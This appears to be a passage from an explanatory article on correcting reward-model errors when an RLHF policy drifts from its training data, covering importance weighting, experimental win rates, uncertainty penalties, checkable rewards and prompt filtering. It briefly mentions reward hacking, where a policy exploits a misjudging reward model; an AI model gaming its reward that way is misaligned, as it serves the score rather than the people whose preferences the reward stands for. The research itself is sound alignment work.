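Without weights, the response with an example wins 74% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a bonus of about 1.05 for examples. With weights, it wins 50%, so the bonus is zero. The unweighted reward model would have kept rewarding examples in long responses, where most people dislike them. Weighting gives the best single bonus for the responses the policy now writes, but that bonus is still wrong for both long and short responses. Getting both right would take a second parameter.

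This weighting adds noise. Ten stored pairs now carry a quarter of the total weight, and by a standard measure (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) the 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 130 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and includes a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times as large, keeping that term the same size takes 100 times as many comparisons.

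### How well the correction works

Real responses have many tokens, and the ratios multiply across tokens, so the raw weights would be extreme. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times less likely under the new policy then keeps 98.6% of its weight, and one that is $10^{100}$ times less likely keeps 79%. This makes training stable but makes the correction much weaker than the one in the theory.

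In the experiments, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and evaluated the trained policies in place of people. Training ran in two or three stages. Between stages, the program retrained the smaller, learned reward model with new weights and made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. The figures are win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

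| Model and task | Before | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

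The method won in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one in chat, but only the first row is an average of several runs. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements, scoring 70.4% to PPO's 57.0%. In a timed run, the method took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

The evidence that the reweighting caused the gain is weaker. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The comparison also did not include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights. Strengthening the correction by using weaker flattening produced no clear trend, with win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% for powers from 0.001 to 0.03.

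### Why weights cannot supply missing prompts

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the prompt distribution $p(x)$ stays the same, so it cancels out of the formula for $w$. If the prompt distribution also changed, to $p'(x)$, the weight would need the extra factor $p'(x)/p(x)$, which is the coverage ratio for prompts.

Now suppose that the new set includes requests for help with medical letters and the comparison data contains none. The factor has a zero in its denominator, and there is no stored comparison to multiply by it. The training loss doesn't depend on how the reward model scores medical letters. The model will still produce scores for them, extrapolated from other prompts, but nothing in the data shows whether those scores are right.

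The ratio always exists for responses, but a finite dataset can miss rare kinds of response just as it can miss rare prompts. A kind that the original model writes once in ten million responses would have about a 95% chance of being absent from Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 pairs, and reweighting could not make up for its absence either.

### Reusing stored comparisons or collecting new ones

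The remedies differ most in whether they bring in information about prompts that the comparison data lacks.

| Remedy | What it costs | Effect on missing kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight or reselect stored comparisons | Retraining the reward model | None |
| Retrain on fresh comparisons | New labels in every round | Covers them if labellers can judge the answers |
| Train policy and reward model together | New labels and a harder optimisation | Covers them only if the new comparisons include them |
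| Penalise uncertain rewards | Several reward models or a worst-case search | Limits the damage |
| Use checkable rewards | A test or reference answer for each prompt | Covers those with checkable answers |
| Restrict the prompts | A filter, and the loss of some useful prompts | Leaves them out |

Selecting comparisons takes little compute and is an alternative to weighting them. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training, looked for stored comparisons with responses similar to the policy's current ones, and fine-tuned the reward model on 2,000 of them. They tried four selection rules on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. After two rounds, the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy trained on 2,000 records. Against a PPO policy trained on 75,000 records, the policies from two of the rules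 won 55% and those from the other two won 41%. Each round took about an hour and a half, compared with 56 hours for the 75,000-record run. Two of the win rates rose by 18 and 19 points in the second round while the others barely changed, which suggests the test was noisy, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a large model.

New comparisons can cover new prompts as well as new responses, as they did in Anthropic's weekly rounds with crowdworkers. How much they help depends on how training uses them. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) had GPT-4 label new pairs of responses to a fixed set of prompts throughout training. Simply adding these comparisons to the reward model's data and continuing with PPO raised the average over five benchmarks by only 0.7 points for LLaMA2-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B, compared with PPO on a stored set.

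Jia's own method, PbPO, trains the policy and the reward model against each other:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\big[J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}, r)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is the policy from the previous round, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that fits the collected comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The policy is trained to improve on $\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}$ even under the least favourable of these functions. A second policy generates responses that differ in ways few earlier comparisons cover, much as APO selects uncertain pairs.

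After 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, PbPO averaged 57.1% with LLaMA2-7B and 71.8% with Qwen2-7B, compared with 49.9% and 67.6% for the version that only added comparisons. Removing the worst-case step made the results significantly worse. The benchmarks test the language model's knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether the reward model became more accurate, either in general or on new prompts. Jia's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the reward model can express the true reward, whereas Ackermann and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that it cannot.

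### Penalising uncertainty

PbPO's worst-case step works as a kind of uncertainty penalty. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. One policy change would raise the average reward by 4 under the first function but lower it by 1 under the second, while another would raise it by 1 under both. The worst-case rule picks the second change, even though the first has a higher gain when averaged over the two functions.

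The surviving reward functions may rank any two responses in opposite orders on a kind of prompt that the comparisons never covered. Some may score a formal medical letter higher and others a friendly one, so any change to the policy lowers the score under at least one of them and the policy stays as it was. This protects the policy from a wrong reward, but the policy learns nothing about medical letters.

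Developers can also train several reward models and lower a response's score when the models disagree about it. Ackermann and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models improved alignment, but note that these methods don't directly address the change in distribution. Each additional model also requires another scoring pass. Checking for disagreement can miss errors, because models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake.

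A single reward model's confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the reward model gave to its chosen response, and compared it with accuracy. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points on English text and 20.0 when only the summaries were translated. Small random changes to the words of the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence. A penalty based on confidence would therefore be too weak for moderately unfamiliar responses, which a gradually changing policy is likely to produce.

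### Checkable rewards

A program that checks responses by counting letters or running code works equally well on new prompts. Such programs suit precise instructions, where learned reward models did worst on RewardBench 2. However, the developer needs a correct test or reference answer for each new prompt. Without one, a system may have to generate its own labels, as R-Zero does by majority vote.

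Fixed rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. On two datasets outside this verifier's training data, policies trained with it did significantly better than policies trained with rules. This is encouraging evidence about unfamiliar prompts, but the verifier's task is easier than an ordinary reward model's, because it is given the correct answer and only has to recognise whether the response means the same thing.

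### Keeping to prompts the judge can score

A developer could also discard generated prompts that the reward model is likely to misjudge, but these are hard to recognise. LeVine and colleagues tested a simple detector that computes $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$ using only the reward model's two scores for a pair, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Given one familiar and one translated prompt, both with English summaries, it identified the translated one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With translated summaries instead, it was right 73% of the time.

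This weakness may arise partly because the detector depends on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry comparisons don't determine. A detector that uses the text of the prompt might do better, if the developer has access to the reward model's training prompts.

Shen and colleagues' Pre-PPO filter keeps only low-scoring new prompts, on which they found less reward hacking. It requires a scoring run before training, and a low score doesn't show that the reward is accurate. Testing the reward model on a small labelled sample of each new kind of prompt would check accuracy more directly. But any cautious filter first removes the prompts furthest from the old comparisons, which are the most likely to close a coverage gap.

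### When labellers can't judge the answers

Fresh labels and tests on labelled samples both work only if someone can tell which response is better. A model that keeps rewriting prompts to make them harder will eventually produce some whose answers labellers cannot judge reliably. If labellers are right only 60% of the time on a difficult proof, a majority vote needs about 40 independent labellers to reach 90% accuracy. If a persuasive error misleads most of them, voting lowers accuracy further, as it can in R-Zero.

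Developers can hire specialists, though fewer of them and at a higher price, or give labellers reference answers and tools for checking. They can also use a stronger model to do the labelling, as Jia did with GPT-4 for policies of 7 billion parameters. This is fast and cheap, but the labels are then limited by the labelling model's ability to judge instead of people's, and a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger one to use.
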